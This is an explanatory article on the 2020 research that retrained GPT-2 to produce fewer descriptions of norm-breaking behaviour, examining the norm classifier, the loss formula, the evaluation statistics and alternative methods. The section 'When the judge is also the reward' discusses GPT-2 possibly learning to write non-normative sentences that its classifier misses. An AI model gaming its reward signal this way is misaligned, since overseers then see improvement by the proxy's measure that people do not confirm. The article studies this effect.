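# Brent Harrison and the 2020 research on reducing non-normative text from language models

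## What is non-normative text, and how did Brent Harrison and his colleagues detect it?

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. It imitates its training data, which includes writing about murder and spite as well as good manners. In 2020 Xiangyu Peng, Siyan Li, Spencer Frazier and Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) retrained one such model, GPT-2, to produce fewer descriptions of behaviour that breaks social norms. They call such descriptions non-normative text in their paper *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models*, which they presented at that year's International Conference on Natural Language Generation (INLG).

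Brent Harrison, a computer scientist at the University of Kentucky, helped build the program that the INLG paper relies on, though he is not an author of the paper. The program, which he made with Frazier, Riedl and Md Sultan Al Nahian, labels the behaviour in a sentence as normative or non-normative. The Georgia Tech team adapted it somewhat and used it to decide which of GPT-2's sentences to penalise in training.

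The company OpenAI introduced GPT-2 in February 2019. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that the company trained the model to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI chose the pages by following links that Reddit users had voted up. This method selected for text that readers found interesting or funny, which could easily include trolling and stories with villains. Peng and colleagues point out that internet text mixes the speech of groups with different norms, some of it deliberately offensive, and that stories need antagonists. A model that imitates all this will sometimes describe crime, racism or rudeness even when no one asks for it.

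Fine-tuning means further training an already trained model on a smaller, specific task or set of texts. A classifier is a program that sorts its inputs into a fixed set of categories, as a spam filter does with email. Harrison and his colleagues fine-tuned a language model to make a classifier, and Peng and colleagues used the classifier to fine-tune GPT-2.

### What counts as non-normative

Non-normative text describes behaviour that departs from what a given society expects, and normative text describes behaviour that conforms to it. Among the sentences GPT-2 wrote in the INLG experiments, Peng and colleagues list "He considers himself morally superior to his family because he is wealthy" as non-normative and "He returns home to support his country" as normative.

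Many sentences describe nothing good or bad, and these experiments count them as normative. For example, the classifier's test sentence "Kenobi and Skywalker traveled back to Coruscant to report what had occurred" is labeled normative. The label therefore means only that a sentence describes nothing wrong, so a model could produce less non-normative text by making its writing blander but no kinder.

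Peng and colleagues define non-normative text by the standards that members of a group, organisation or society share. The same act can therefore be normative in one place and non-normative in another, and a non-normative act is not necessarily immoral. The term is also broader than toxic language, the insults and slurs that content filters usually target. On their account, all toxic language is non-normative, but so is a politely worded sentence about forging a friend's signature.

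Programs that detect sentiment, meaning whether a text is positive or negative in tone, are poor at detecting non-normative text. In *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment*, Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues (2025) ran a standard sentiment classifier on sentences from the children's comic that Harrison's group uses for training. It told good behaviour from bad only 62% of the time, when random guessing would be right about half the time. Tone is an unreliable guide because people sometimes describe bad behaviour cheerfully and good behaviour glumly.

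### Stories as teaching material

Harrison and Riedl had been working on the link between stories and norms for some years. In 2016, when both were at Georgia Tech, they built Quixote, a system that turned stories from paid online contributors into rewards for a virtual character. They tested it in a simulated bank robbery in *Learning From Stories* (Harrison and Riedl, 2016). Georgia Tech's *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016) gives the example of a robot that must fetch a prescription quickly. Robbing the pharmacy is fastest, but the rewards from stories are meant to make the robot wait in line and pay.

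The classifier paper describes a way to pursue the same goal with fewer resources. It exists in two versions with the same results. Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) released the first, *Learning Norms from Stories*, in December 2019. The version for the February 2020 AIES conference on AI and ethics has the same title but reverses the first two names, so some people cite it as Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2020). Frazier and Al Nahian contributed equally, and Harrison is the last author on both versions.

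Frazier and colleagues started from a problem with the usual ways of giving machines human values, in which a system infers what people want from demonstrations or stated preferences. Demonstrations take a long time to collect, often fail to carry over to new situations, and convey prohibitions poorly, since it is hard to demonstrate *not* doing something. The researchers proposed giving a system a general sense of acceptable behaviour beforehand, using a classifier that could bias it towards normative actions. They called this a value-aligned prior, after the statistical term for what one assumes before seeing the evidence. They expected the classifier to work alongside demonstrations and, in some cases, perhaps to replace them.

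### Free labels from a comic strip

Training a classifier requires labeled examples, and the labels are usually the hardest part to get. Most stories don't help, because their writers assume readers already know the norms and don't spell them out. Children's stories are more useful, and one American comic strip is especially suitable.

The comic strip *Goofus and Gallant* has run since 1940 and appears monthly in the children's magazine *Highlights*. It shows two boys in the same everyday situation, where Goofus always behaves badly and Gallant always behaves well. Sentences about Goofus's behaviour can therefore be labelled non-normative, and sentences about Gallant's behaviour normative, without anyone judging each one.

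The team used only strips from 1995 to 2017 because the strip's idea of good conduct has changed over the decades. In the 1950s, for example, Gallant held back his tears when he was hurt, but since 2000 he has been more open about his feelings. This selection gave the team 1,387 sentences. The researchers then replaced the boys' names with pronouns such as "he" or "they". Otherwise, a classifier could have scored perfectly by looking for the word "Goofus" and been useless on any other text. They used half of the sentences for training and the other half for testing.

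The free labels give each sentence one of two marks, with no room for degree or for mixed conduct. Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues mention a boy who tells his father he thinks he has broken the camera, and apologizes. Their classifiers have trouble with cases like this, which combine something bad (breaking the camera) with something good (owning up).

### How BERT turns a sentence into a label

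Frazier and colleagues tried four kinds of model, and BERT, a language model from Google, did best on the comic. BERT uses the words on both sides of a gap, whereas GPT-2 predicts the next word only from the words before it. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained it on about 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the word fragments at random, hid most of them, and had the model predict the originals from the surrounding text. They also trained it to tell whether one sentence really followed another. A model that can fill such gaps has learned a good deal about how words depend on their context before it is given any labeled examples.

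The step from there to a classifier is short. BERT places a special marker in front of every input and computes a list of numbers for the marker and for each word fragment, layer by layer, with every position drawing on all the others. By the last layer the marker's list, call it *C*, can serve as a summary of the whole sentence. In the smaller version of BERT it has 768 entries. Fine-tuning adds one new component, a grid of weights *W* with one row for each label. Multiplying *C* by the two rows gives two scores, *z*₁ for normative and *z*₂ for non-normative, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns these into probabilities:

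p(normative) = exp(*z*₁) / (exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂))

For the sentence "He finished his chores before playing", an example from *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021), the first score should be higher. Scores of 2 and 0, for example, would give a probability of 0.88 that the sentence is normative. The program then outputs the more likely label.

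During training, the program compares this probability with the comic's label and adjusts *W* and all of BERT's existing parameters to reduce the error. Performance was best after six passes through the training sentences. The paper doesn't mention a third set of sentences for choosing when to stop, so the team may have used the test scores, which would make the result look slightly better than it should.

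### Accuracy on the comic

The fine-tuned BERT correctly labeled 90.8% of the examples from the half of the comic held out from training. Without training on the comic, the same model scored 61.4%, so general knowledge of English was not enough. The Bi-LSTM, an older type of network, scored 68.7%. DPCNN, a network designed for sentiment analysis, scored 75.4%, and XLNet, a close relative of BERT, scored 84.6%.

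Twenty human participants did the same task and agreed with the comic 81.8% of the time. BERT did better, but its result is less impressive because it had been trained on almost 700 sentences from this strip, which the participants presumably had not studied, and so could pick up the strip's habits of phrasing along with its morals. The human figure is more useful as a check on the labels, since it shows that a fair number of the sentences are ambiguous without the names and pictures.

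### Does it work on other stories?

The classifier would be of little use as a prior if it only worked on *Goofus and Gallant*, so Frazier and colleagues tested it on two collections of sentences unrelated to the comic. The first comes from *Plotto*, a 1920s handbook for fiction writers that catalogues plot points, such as a man who forges a friend's name to escape his debts. The second comes from fan-written plot summaries of science fiction, including *Star Trek*, *Doctor Who* and *Star Wars*.

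They tested the classifier on each collection in two ways. In zero-shot transfer, they applied the classifier trained on the comic to the new text with no further training. In the other test, they first trained it further on labelled sentences from the new collection. The table gives the results for BERT. The correlation column is explained below, and the last column shows the score a program would get by always choosing the more common label in that collection, calculated from the accuracy, precision and recall figures in the paper.

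| Test sentences | Further training | Accuracy | Correlation | Always the commoner label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comic (unseen half) | none | 90.8% | 0.818 | about 51% |
| *Plotto* | none | 74.1% | 0.338 | about 74% |
| *Plotto* | some | 83.8% | 0.544 | about 74% |
| Science fiction | none | 65.0% | 0.381 | about 63% |
| Science fiction | some | 87.4% | 0.747 | about 63% |

The zero-shot accuracies are less impressive when read alongside the correlations in the last column. BERT's 74.1% on *Plotto* is about what a program could score without understanding the text. Two of the weaker models, the Bi-LSTM and DPCNN networks, seem to have come close to doing that. After some training on *Plotto*, they scored 73.7% and 74.8%, but with correlations of only 0.064 and 0.103.

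This correlation, the Matthews correlation coefficient, is the better evidence here, because a program cannot raise it by favouring the commoner label. Its formula is

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

where TP and TN count the correct labels of each type and FP and FN count the two types of mistake. Perfect labelling gives 1. A program that always prints the same label has a zero in both products on the top line, and by convention its score is 0.

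BERT's 0.338 on *Plotto* is well above that. Out of every 100 plot points, about 26 carry the rarer label, which is presumably "normative", since the book is a catalogue of conflicts. The classifier found roughly 14 of these, missed 12, and wrongly put the label on about 14 other plot points. A program that never used the rarer label would make the same number of mistakes, 26. But half of the classifier's "normative" labels were right, compared with a quarter for random labelling. This shows weak transfer from the comic to a 1920s plot handbook, so the paper's phrase "strong prior" is too generous for the zero-shot result.

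The choice of model also matters. XLNet did better than BERT on science fiction without further training (73.1%, correlation 0.427) but much worse on *Plotto* (54.3%), so someone working with a third kind of text would not know in advance which to pick. Peng and colleagues later found that the comic-trained classifier did not transfer well to ROCStories, a collection of five-sentence stories about everyday life, so they trained a new one on ROCStories using their own labels. The poor transfer is a little surprising, since the comic is also about everyday life.

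Further training on at most a few hundred labelled sentences from the new collection raised the correlation substantially, to 0.544 on *Plotto* and 0.747 on science fiction. Peng and colleagues used versions further trained in this way for both collections, so these figures are the better guide to the quality of their reward. Al Nahian and colleagues' 2021 paper gives 83% and 85% as the classifier's zero-shot accuracies, but the original results include no accuracy that high without further training.

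### How the test sentences got their labels

*Plotto* and the science-fiction summaries have no character like Goofus whose actions can be labelled as bad automatically, so the team paid online workers to label the sentences, with five workers for each one. It first removed overtly racist or misogynistic plot points from *Plotto*, which cut the number from 1,462 to 900. From 4,592 science-fiction sentences, it selected 800 events that characters cause, splitting sentences that contained both good and bad behaviour.

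Then it dropped the sentences on which the workers disagreed. It removed a plot point if more than one of the five workers dissented, and a science-fiction sentence if any of them did. This left 555 of the 900 plot points and 445 of the 800 science-fiction events. Dropping them was sensible, since a sentence without an agreed label cannot show whether a classifier is right. But it made the test easier, because the sentences removed, around two in five, were the ones people found hard. Ordinary text includes such doubtful cases, so a classifier that has to label all of it will probably do worse than these figures suggest.

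A further complication is that the team asked the workers whether the behaviour would be surprising or unsurprising in its context, which for science fiction meant the fictional universe. Surprise is a reasonable stand-in for a broken norm, since norms are about what people expect of one another, but people may expect a villain's betrayal and be surprised by an act of great generosity. Some of the classifier's apparent errors on the new texts may come from this mismatch between surprise and the standard of proper behaviour in the comic.

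### Two limits the authors admit

The classifier is based on the norms of one society. Frazier and colleagues acknowledge that the comic reflects Western and specifically American values. Peng and colleagues narrow this to the American mainstream, adding that culture varies even within the United States. Frazier and colleagues suggest retraining the classifier on labelled material that reflects other value systems. Retraining is easy enough technically, but it requires another body of stories in which the good and bad examples are already marked, and Peng and colleagues concede that such sources are hard to find. They also say they cannot be sure their results would hold with a classifier trained on different material.

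The second limit is that the classifier receives one sentence at a time, without the preceding text. "He took the money" might describe a theft or a man collecting his wages. Such ambiguity is common in fiction because, as Peng and colleagues note, heroes often do violent things for ends that readers approve of. The classifier can also miss a sentence that looks harmless alone but is cruel in context, and GPT-2 would then get no penalty for writing it.

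## How was the classifier used to retrain GPT-2?

To retrain GPT-2, Peng and colleagues had to convert the classifier's label for each sentence into a number that the training program could use to adjust GPT-2's parameters, the millions of learned values that determine which word comes next. They describe their method as a policy gradient, a kind of reinforcement learning in which training scores a model's outputs and makes high-scoring ones more likely. The procedure is easy to follow, but the formula at its centre is a problem because, on one natural reading, it makes non-normative sentences more likely.

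### The training loop

The team used the smallest version of GPT-2. They put its size at 117 million parameters, while *Inferring the Reader* (2021), a later paper on story writing by three of the same researchers, counts 124 million for the small model. They first fine-tuned it in the ordinary way on a collection of stories, so that it would write in the style of that collection. Then they ran a loop:

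1. Give GPT-2 sentences from the stories as prompts.
2. Let it continue each prompt for up to 60 tokens (words or word fragments), and cut the result at the first punctuation mark.
3. Run the classifier on each continuation, which gives 1 for normative and 0 for non-normative.
4. Turn the label into a penalty and add it to the training loss, the number that training tries to make smaller.
5. Update GPT-2's parameters and start again with the same prompts.

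Cutting the continuations in step 2 suits the classifier, which works on single sentences, though a continuation that stops at a comma may be only part of a sentence. Reusing the prompts makes the rounds comparable, but it also gives GPT-2 many chances to adapt to those prompts, so a fair test needs different ones.

During this loop the team froze most of the network, so the updates changed only a small part of it. They did this because the story collections were small. A network with over 100 million adjustable values can memorise a text as short as *Plotto*. It would then do well on the sentences it had trained on and badly on anything else, a failure known as overfitting. Freezing most of the values leaves less room for memorising. It also preserves most of what GPT-2 learned from the web, including how to describe a robbery. The retraining can make such descriptions rarer, but it probably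 doesn't remove the ability to write them.

### One label for the whole sentence

The classifier evaluates a continuation only after it is complete. Peng and colleagues contrast this with Plug and Play Language Models, a 2019 method that steers a model as it generates each word.

Classifying whole sentences makes sense because single words rarely break a norm. "He stabbed" could continue with "his brother" or "the potato", and a program that checked only the verb would treat both the same. The classifier was also trained on full sentences, so its output on half a sentence would be unreliable.

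The label doesn't show which words made a sentence non-normative. If GPT-2 writes "He forged his friend's signature", the same penalty applies to "his" and "friend's" as to "forged". This should partly even out over many sentences, since "his" also appears in normative sentences and "forged" seldom does. But that takes a lot of examples, and the collections were small.

### How a label becomes a penalty

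At each position in a sentence, GPT-2 assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training compares these probabilities with a target word, the word that is supposed to come next. The word loss is the negative logarithm of the target word's probability, so it is small when the model expected that word and large when it did not. The average over a sentence of *n* target words *y*₁ to *y*ₙ is

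L = −(1/n) × (log p(*y*₁) + … + log p(*y*ₙ))

An average loss of 4 means that the model gave the target words a probability of about 2% each (e⁻⁴ is 0.018).

Ordinary fine-tuning makes L as small as possible. In the October 2020 version of their paper, the one they presented at INLG, Peng and colleagues add a penalty *u* that depends on the classifier's label *C*:

loss = L + *u*, where *u* = ρβ(1 − *C*)L and β = 1 − 0.05*i*

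For a normative sentence, *C* is 1, so the penalty is zero and the loss is L. For a non-normative sentence, *C* is 0 and the penalty is ρβL. The constant ρ sets the strength of the penalty, and β weakens it as the round number *i* increases. The table shows an illustrative case with L = 4 and ρ = 1.

| Round | β | Loss, normative sentence | Loss, non-normative sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 4.0 | 7.6 |
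| 10 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 20 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The penalty falls to zero by round 20 and would turn negative in any later round. Peng and colleagues don't give the value of ρ they used, so the real gap between the two columns could have been much larger or smaller.

### Which way does the penalty push?

L measures how unlikely the target words are, and training lowers L by making those words more likely. Multiplying L by 1.9, as in round 2 of the example, strengthens the push toward those words, so the "penalty" doesn't necessarily teach the model to avoid whatever incurs it. The result depends on what the target words are, and there are two possibilities.

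The first possibility is that the targets are GPT-2's own continuation. Suppose it writes "He robbed the shop", four words with an average loss of 4, and the classifier labels the sentence non-normative. If training lowers the average to 3, GPT-2 becomes about 55 times as likely to write that sentence after the same prompt. Training also makes normative sentences more likely, but less strongly, because their loss includes no penalty. With these targets, the formula as printed therefore favours non-normative text, the opposite of the aim.

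The second candidate is the sentence that comes next in the original story. If the prompt describes a man who needs medicine, GPT-2 might generate a sentence in which he robs the pharmacy, while the story's author wrote that he waits in line. Training then pushes GPT-2 towards the author's sentence, and in round 2 the push is 1.9 times as strong as it would have been if GPT-2's sentence had been normative. This is sensible, but it is ordinary supervised training with extra weight on the places where the model went wrong. Training doesn't directly penalize the robbery, which becomes less likely only because the author's words become more likely.

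This reading also works only if the source texts contain less non-normative behavior than GPT-2's output. That is doubtful for *Plotto*, where most plot points are presumably non-normative. Further training on *Plotto*'s sentences should teach a model to write about forgery and betrayal, so a clear fall in non-normative text on that collection would count against this reading.

### How an ordinary policy gradient works

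A standard policy gradient has no such ambiguity, because the score controls the direction of each step as well as its size. Harrison and Riedl had both worked on an example. Tambwekar, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2018), in *Controllable Neural Story Plot Generation via Reward Shaping*, trained a model to write plots that lead to a chosen event, such as a marriage. The model picks a next event *e*, and the program looks up a reward *R* for the event's verb, which is higher if the verb tends to come shortly before the goal in real plots. The program then moves the model's parameters, θ, in the direction

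*R* × ∇ log P(*e* | previous event; θ)

The part after the multiplication sign is the direction that makes event *e* more likely. A large reward gives a big step that way, a reward of zero gives no step, and a negative reward gives a step in the opposite direction.

With this method, about 94% of the plots reached their goal, compared with 38% for the model before the extra training. The researchers got this result by combining the reward with a restriction on which verbs the model could choose next. Without the restriction, only 20% of plots reached the goal, which is worse than with no reinforcement learning.

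If the targets are GPT-2's own words, the October formula is equivalent to giving a normative sentence a reward of 1 and a non-normative sentence a reward of 1.9 in round 2 with ρ = 1. An ordinary policy gradient would reverse these rewards or give the non-normative sentence a negative one.

### The January version

Peng and colleagues released an earlier version of the paper in January 2020. It cites the work of Tambwekar and colleagues as a similar technique, but its formula has a different flaw. The penalty it adds to L is the classifier's 0-or-1 label itself.

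Taken literally, the January formula trains GPT-2 as if there were no classifier. To update a model, a training program calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would change the loss. By then, GPT-2 has written the sentence and the classifier has labelled it, so a tiny change in a parameter doesn't change the label. The label is therefore a constant, and adding a constant to the loss doesn't affect the updates. With L = 4, one sentence would have a loss of 4 and the other a loss of 5, but the training steps would be identical.

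The October version fixes this by multiplying the label by L, which does change with the parameters. This lets the classifier influence training but doesn't establish in which direction.

### Evidence on what the program did

The October text is unclear about whether the targets come from the story's real next sentence or the model's own output. Peng and colleagues call each target the "ground truth index", which suggests the real next sentence because the phrase normally refers to the correct word in the training data. But they also describe using the model's output sentences "to even further fine-tune the model", and a policy gradient by definition learns from a model's own output. They also write that normative sentences get a loss close to zero, which fits neither reading because their formula gives such sentences the full L.

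The drop in non-normative text in the experiments is also strong evidence that the program did not do the reverse of what its authors intended. Either the targets were the real next sentences, or the code differed from the printed formula.

Two later papers make the second explanation plausible. The clearer case is *Inferring the Reader*, which says that the 2020 paper inspired its technique. It computes the loss on text that the model itself wrote, and multiplies the loss of rejected text by ρ. The main text says that ρ is at least 1, which would again favour the rejected text, but the appendix reports a value of 0.001. With that value, rejected text contributes almost nothing to the loss, and the model learns mainly by imitating the output that passed the check. This is a reasonable way to train a model, but it is the opposite of what the main text describes.

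A small ρ would not fix the 2020 formula in the same way, because that formula adds the penalty to L. If ρ were 0.001, the loss for a non-normative sentence would be at most 1.001 times L, so the training would hardly distinguish it from a normative one.

The other case is a system that writes product descriptions for clothes. *XFBoost* (Peng and Sollami, 2022) reuses the 2020 loss without β, again with ρ at least 1 and "ground truth" targets. The paper is inconsistent about what the label 0 means. In the explanation of the formula, 0 marks a description that people did not like, so the penalty falls on bad descriptions. But the account of how the labeling program was trained uses 0 for a description that people preferred. If the code followed this second definition and took its targets from the model's own output, the "penalty" would fall on good descriptions and push the model toward writing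 them.

The training did work in that case, as human judges rated the descriptions significantly more accurate afterwards and about the same in grammar and attractiveness. A similar swap of 0 and 1 in the 2020 code would explain why GPT-2 improved despite the formula, but the paper contains no direct evidence of one.

The code would show how the team retrained GPT-2 in 2020, but Peng and colleagues do not seem to have released it. The conference's archive lists a PDF of the paper and no software. *Inferring the Reader* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2022), published at a later conference, links to a public code repository. However, that project multiplies the loss of rejected text, whereas the 2020 formula adds a penalty, so its code could offer only indirect evidence about the earlier retraining.

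## How much did non-normative text fall, and how sound is the evidence?

Peng and colleagues paid crowd workers to judge GPT-2's continuations from before and after the retraining. At least three workers judged each sentence. The share of sentences they judged non-normative fell on all three story collections, by 8 to 36 percentage points.

The team also checked its classifiers against human judgements of sentences written by GPT-2, and the two agreed on 81% to 90% of the sentences. That is accurate enough for a training signal, since some of the errors cancel out over many sentences. It is less adequate for measuring the outcome, because a classifier with an error rate of 10% to 19% can easily misjudge a change of 8 points, so the human figures are more reliable.

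### Results on the three story collections

| Collection | Classifier used for the penalty | Non-normative before | Non-normative after | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROCStories (everyday life) | trained on new ROCStories labels | 58.5% | 22.6% | 61% |
| *Plotto* | comic-trained, then trained further on *Plotto* | 72.9% | 53.1% | 27% |
| Science fiction | comic-trained, then trained further on science fiction | 26.6% | 18.3% | 31% |

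Peng and colleagues say in their abstract that the method reduces non-normative text by 27–61%. These are relative falls, so the changes in percentage points are smaller. On *Plotto*, GPT-2 went from about 73 non-normative sentences in every 100 to 53, a fall of 27%. On science fiction, a fall of 31% means 8 fewer in every 100.

The 61% result provides little evidence about the classifier that Harrison helped build, because the team used a different one for ROCStories. They used Harrison's classifier for the other two collections, where non-normative text fell by 27% and 31%, in each case after further training on that collection. ROCStories also differs from those collections in subject matter, so the figures can't show why the method worked best there.

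The team had also already fine-tuned the "before" models on each story collection, so they were not GPT-2 as OpenAI released it, and their output had come to resemble those stories. The *Plotto* model's 72.9% is close to the book's own share, about 74% by the labels that Frazier and colleagues collected. The retraining probably removed some material that the earlier fine-tuning had introduced.

The *Plotto* result also suggests that the classifier's label steered GPT-2 away from non-normative sentences, although the printed penalty formula doesn't explain how. If the program had only taught GPT-2 to copy the real next sentence, its output should have stayed near the book's own 74% rather than falling to 53%. This evidence is weak because the fall is only just larger than chance would explain.

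### Toxicity and sentiment

The team repeated the retraining with classifiers for toxicity and sentiment in place of the normative one. The share of bad sentences fell much more when the baseline had trained only on bad text, from 57% to 31% in one run and from 76% to 42% in the other. When the baseline had trained on a balanced mixture, the share fell from 33% to 29% and from 36% to 30%.

A model trained only on non-normative text is an artificial starting point, and a method can look impressive just by undoing that training. The balanced baselines are closer to what a developer would have, and their relative falls were only 12% and 17%, well below the range in the abstract. A low starting share of non-normative text can't fully explain these smaller falls, since the science-fiction model started even lower and its share fell by 31%.

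### Could the falls be due to chance?

GPT-2 picks its words partly at random, so two batches of sentences from the same model would contain somewhat different numbers of non-normative ones. A standard test for two proportions shows whether a difference is larger than this kind of luck would usually produce. The calculation below is not from the paper. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares before and after, *p* is their average, and people judge *n* sentences from each model, then

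*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

By convention, a difference exceeds chance if *z* is above 1.96. Two equally good models would differ by that much, in one direction or the other, about one time in 20. Turning the formula round gives the number of sentences that each comparison needs:

*n* = 2 × 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

| Comparison | Sentences needed from each model | Does the result exceed chance? |
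|---|---|---|
| ROCStories, 58.5% to 22.6% | about 15 | yes |
| *Plotto*, 72.9% to 53.1% | about 46 | only just |
| Science fiction, 26.6% to 18.3% | about 195 | yes |
| Balanced baseline, 33% to 29% | about 1,030 | no |
| Balanced baseline, 36% to 30% | about 470 | no |

The last column applies the test to the number of sentences in the paper's experiments. Despite the two failures, retraining may well have had a real effect of 4 or 6 points on the balanced models, but it would take many more sentences to tell.

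The 20-point fall on *Plotto* is an uncertain estimate. It only just passes the significance test, so plausible values run from almost no fall to one of nearly 40 points. There is also reason to expect that the true fall is smaller than 20 points. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) explains that small experiments detect an effect mostly when luck has inflated it, so their significant results tend to be overestimates.

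Small evaluations were normal in this field. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, a 2022 review of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites a survey in which the median human evaluation covered 100 texts and only 23% of papers on text generation reported any statistical analysis of their results.

The test above accounts only for chance in which sentences were sampled. Training also involves chance, so a second retraining with the same settings would produce a slightly different model. The test also treats the sentences as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is if several of them continue the same prompt.

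### When the judge is also the reward

On science fiction, non-normative text fell by 55% according to the classifier's labels, but by 31% according to human judgements. The classifier had supplied the penalty during training, so GPT-2 may have learned to write sentences that the classifier accepts but people still judge non-normative.

Ordinary classifier errors would not explain why the classifier reported a larger fall than people did. If the classifier were right 85% of the time on both kinds of sentence, before and after retraining, it would label about 34% of sentences non-normative when the true share was 26.6%, and about 28% when it was 18.3%. That is a relative fall of about 17%, rather than the true 31%. Any fixed error rates would also make the relative fall look smaller, because false alarms add to both figures. To report a larger fall, the classifier must have missed more bad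 sentences or wrongly flagged fewer good ones after retraining, unless the difference comes from chance in the sampling. Chance could account for part of it, but a larger fall is also what one would expect if GPT-2 had learned to write non-normative sentences that the classifier misses.

Researchers call this over-optimisation: a model trained on an imperfect stand-in for what people want keeps improving by the stand-in's measure after the real improvement has slowed or reversed. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much of it to expect from a given amount of human feedback. In their model, the real gain from training grows at most in proportion to

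√(min{log *M*, *K*})

where *M* is the number of human comparisons behind the reward and *K* measures how far training has moved the model from its starting point. Once *K* passes roughly log *M*, more training brings no further real gain and risks doing harm. The logarithm makes extra feedback surprisingly weak: going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about 40%. The experiments by Aouad and colleagues used pairs of answers ranked by preference, so the formula doesn't carry over directly to a classifier with two labels. But it does suggest that a reward learned from a few hundred labelled science-fiction sentences can support only a modest amount of retraining.

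The usual precaution is to evaluate a model with a different judge from the one that supplied its reward. *Designing Reward Signals for Portable Query Generation* (2026), a paper on job searches, describes training a model against one language model's scores and evaluating it mainly with a language model from a different family, which used separate criteria. Peng and colleagues did better by asking people to judge the text. Without those judgements, the 55% figure would have looked like a success.

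Classifiers can also flag text that people do not consider toxic. At DeepMind, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, found that after strong measures against toxicity, most of the sentences that a widely used classifier still scored as very toxic were not toxic according to human raters. Many of these false positives merely mentioned an identity, and the word "gay" was a frequent trigger. Toxicity also fell by human ratings, so the automatic scores were right about the overall trend, but they were much less reliable for the sentences still scored as very toxic.

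### Did the writing get worse?

A model could avoid non-normative text by writing nonsense, so Peng and colleagues checked for this with perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per word. A loss of 4 gives a perplexity of about 55, which is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 55 equally likely words. Perplexity held roughly steady on the stories, which suggests that GPT-2 remained about as fluent as before, but it rose in the toxicity experiments.

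A model that has learned to avoid toxic text should also become worse at predicting it, so a rise in loss isn't always a sign of damage. Welbl and colleagues measured the two effects separately in a model trained on heavily filtered web pages. Its average loss rose by 7% on the least toxic documents and by 34% on the most toxic ones. Human raters saw little difference in how grammatical or comprehensible its writing was. Part of the rise in the 2020 toxicity experiments could have the same harmless cause, if the test text included toxic comments.

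Steady perplexity doesn't rule out bland text, though. A model that replaced a theft with a walk to the shops would produce less non-normative text and still be fluent.

### The missing comparison

The team compared its retrained models only with the same models before retraining. It did not test any other method on the same task, whether Plug and Play Language Models or something simpler. The experiments therefore show that retraining had an effect, but not that it was a good way to reduce non-normative text.

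An obvious alternative is to filter GPT-2's output instead of retraining the model. A program could use the existing classifier to check each continuation, discard it if it is labeled non-normative, and have GPT-2 generate another. Welbl and colleagues tested a filter of this kind for toxicity, with a limit of four attempts. They generated 25 continuations for each harmless prompt and measured the share of prompts with at least one continuation that a separate classifier labeled toxic. The filter cut that share from 44% to 5%.

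A rough calculation, again not from the paper, estimates how well such a filter might have worked on the stories. It assumes that the classifier is right 85% of the time on both normative and non-normative sentences, that each prompt gets up to four attempts, and that the last attempt is accepted regardless of its label.

| Collection | Before | After retraining (human judgement) | With a filter (calculated) |
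|---|---|---|---|
| ROCStories | 58.5% | 22.6% | about 27% |
| *Plotto* | 72.9% | 53.1% | about 44% |
| Science fiction | 26.6% | 18.3% | about 7% |

By these estimates, the filter does slightly worse than retraining on ROCStories and better on the other two collections. But the estimates overstate how well the filter works, because they treat the four attempts as unrelated. In practice, a prompt about a man with a knife will tend to get violent continuations every time, and the classifier will tend to repeat its mistakes. A filter also needs up to four times as much computing for every sentence, whereas retraining happens only once. Still, given these estimates, it is quite possible that the simpler method would have matched retraining on the two collections that used Harrison's classifier, and a direct test would have taken little effort.

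### Bad behaviour in a cheerful tone

The sentiment experiments can't replace experiments on norms. Peng and colleagues compared sentiment and normativity labels for 600 sentences and found that the labels conflicted in 46.9% of cases. Two unrelated labels that each split the sentences evenly would conflict about half the time, so sentiment was almost no help in predicting whether these sentences were normative.

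It is easy to construct sentences whose sentiment conflicts with their normativity. "She was delighted that nobody had noticed the missing money" has a positive tone but describes getting away with something, while "He wept at his friend's funeral" is sad but describes proper behaviour. A developer who used sentiment as a convenient substitute for normativity would penalise the second sentence and not the first.

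### Describing is not endorsing

Even a perfect normative classifier would measure only the behaviour a sentence describes. "The butler poisoned his employer" is non-normative whether it comes from a detective story, a news report or someone who admires the butler. A fall in the share of such sentences means that GPT-2 writes about bad conduct less often, but not that it portrays bad conduct less favourably or that a reader would find its stories more moral.

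Programs have trouble telling these cases apart even when asked to. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) studied the related problem of distinguishing between using hateful or false words and quoting them to object. GPT-4 mistook quotation for use in 20% of replies to hate speech and 23% of replies to misinformation. Explaining the distinction in the prompt reduced the errors, and newer models probably make fewer of them. But GPT-4 was already far more capable than the 2020 classifier, which received only a single sentence and had no label for the writer's attitude.

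In fiction, the penalty can also remove something the story needs. A model that never wrote a non-normative sentence would be useless for continuing *Plotto*. Chatbots may already have a version of this problem. In *Too Good to be Bad* (2025), Yi, Jiang and colleagues had a range of chatbots play 800 characters, from saints to villains, and used language models to score how well each performance fitted the character. The average score fell from 3.21 for the most virtuous characters to 2.62 for the villains, with the sharpest drop between well-meaning characters with flaws and merely selfish ones. When a role called for subtle manipulation, the chatbots often produced crude aggression instead.

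Yi and colleagues attribute models' poor portrayal of villains to safety training, and the models with the most safety training did especially badly. That comparison can't isolate the cause, because the models come from different companies and differ in many other ways. The explanation is still plausible, and the 2020 method would probably have a similar effect, since it penalizes a villain's lie in the same way as a hero's.

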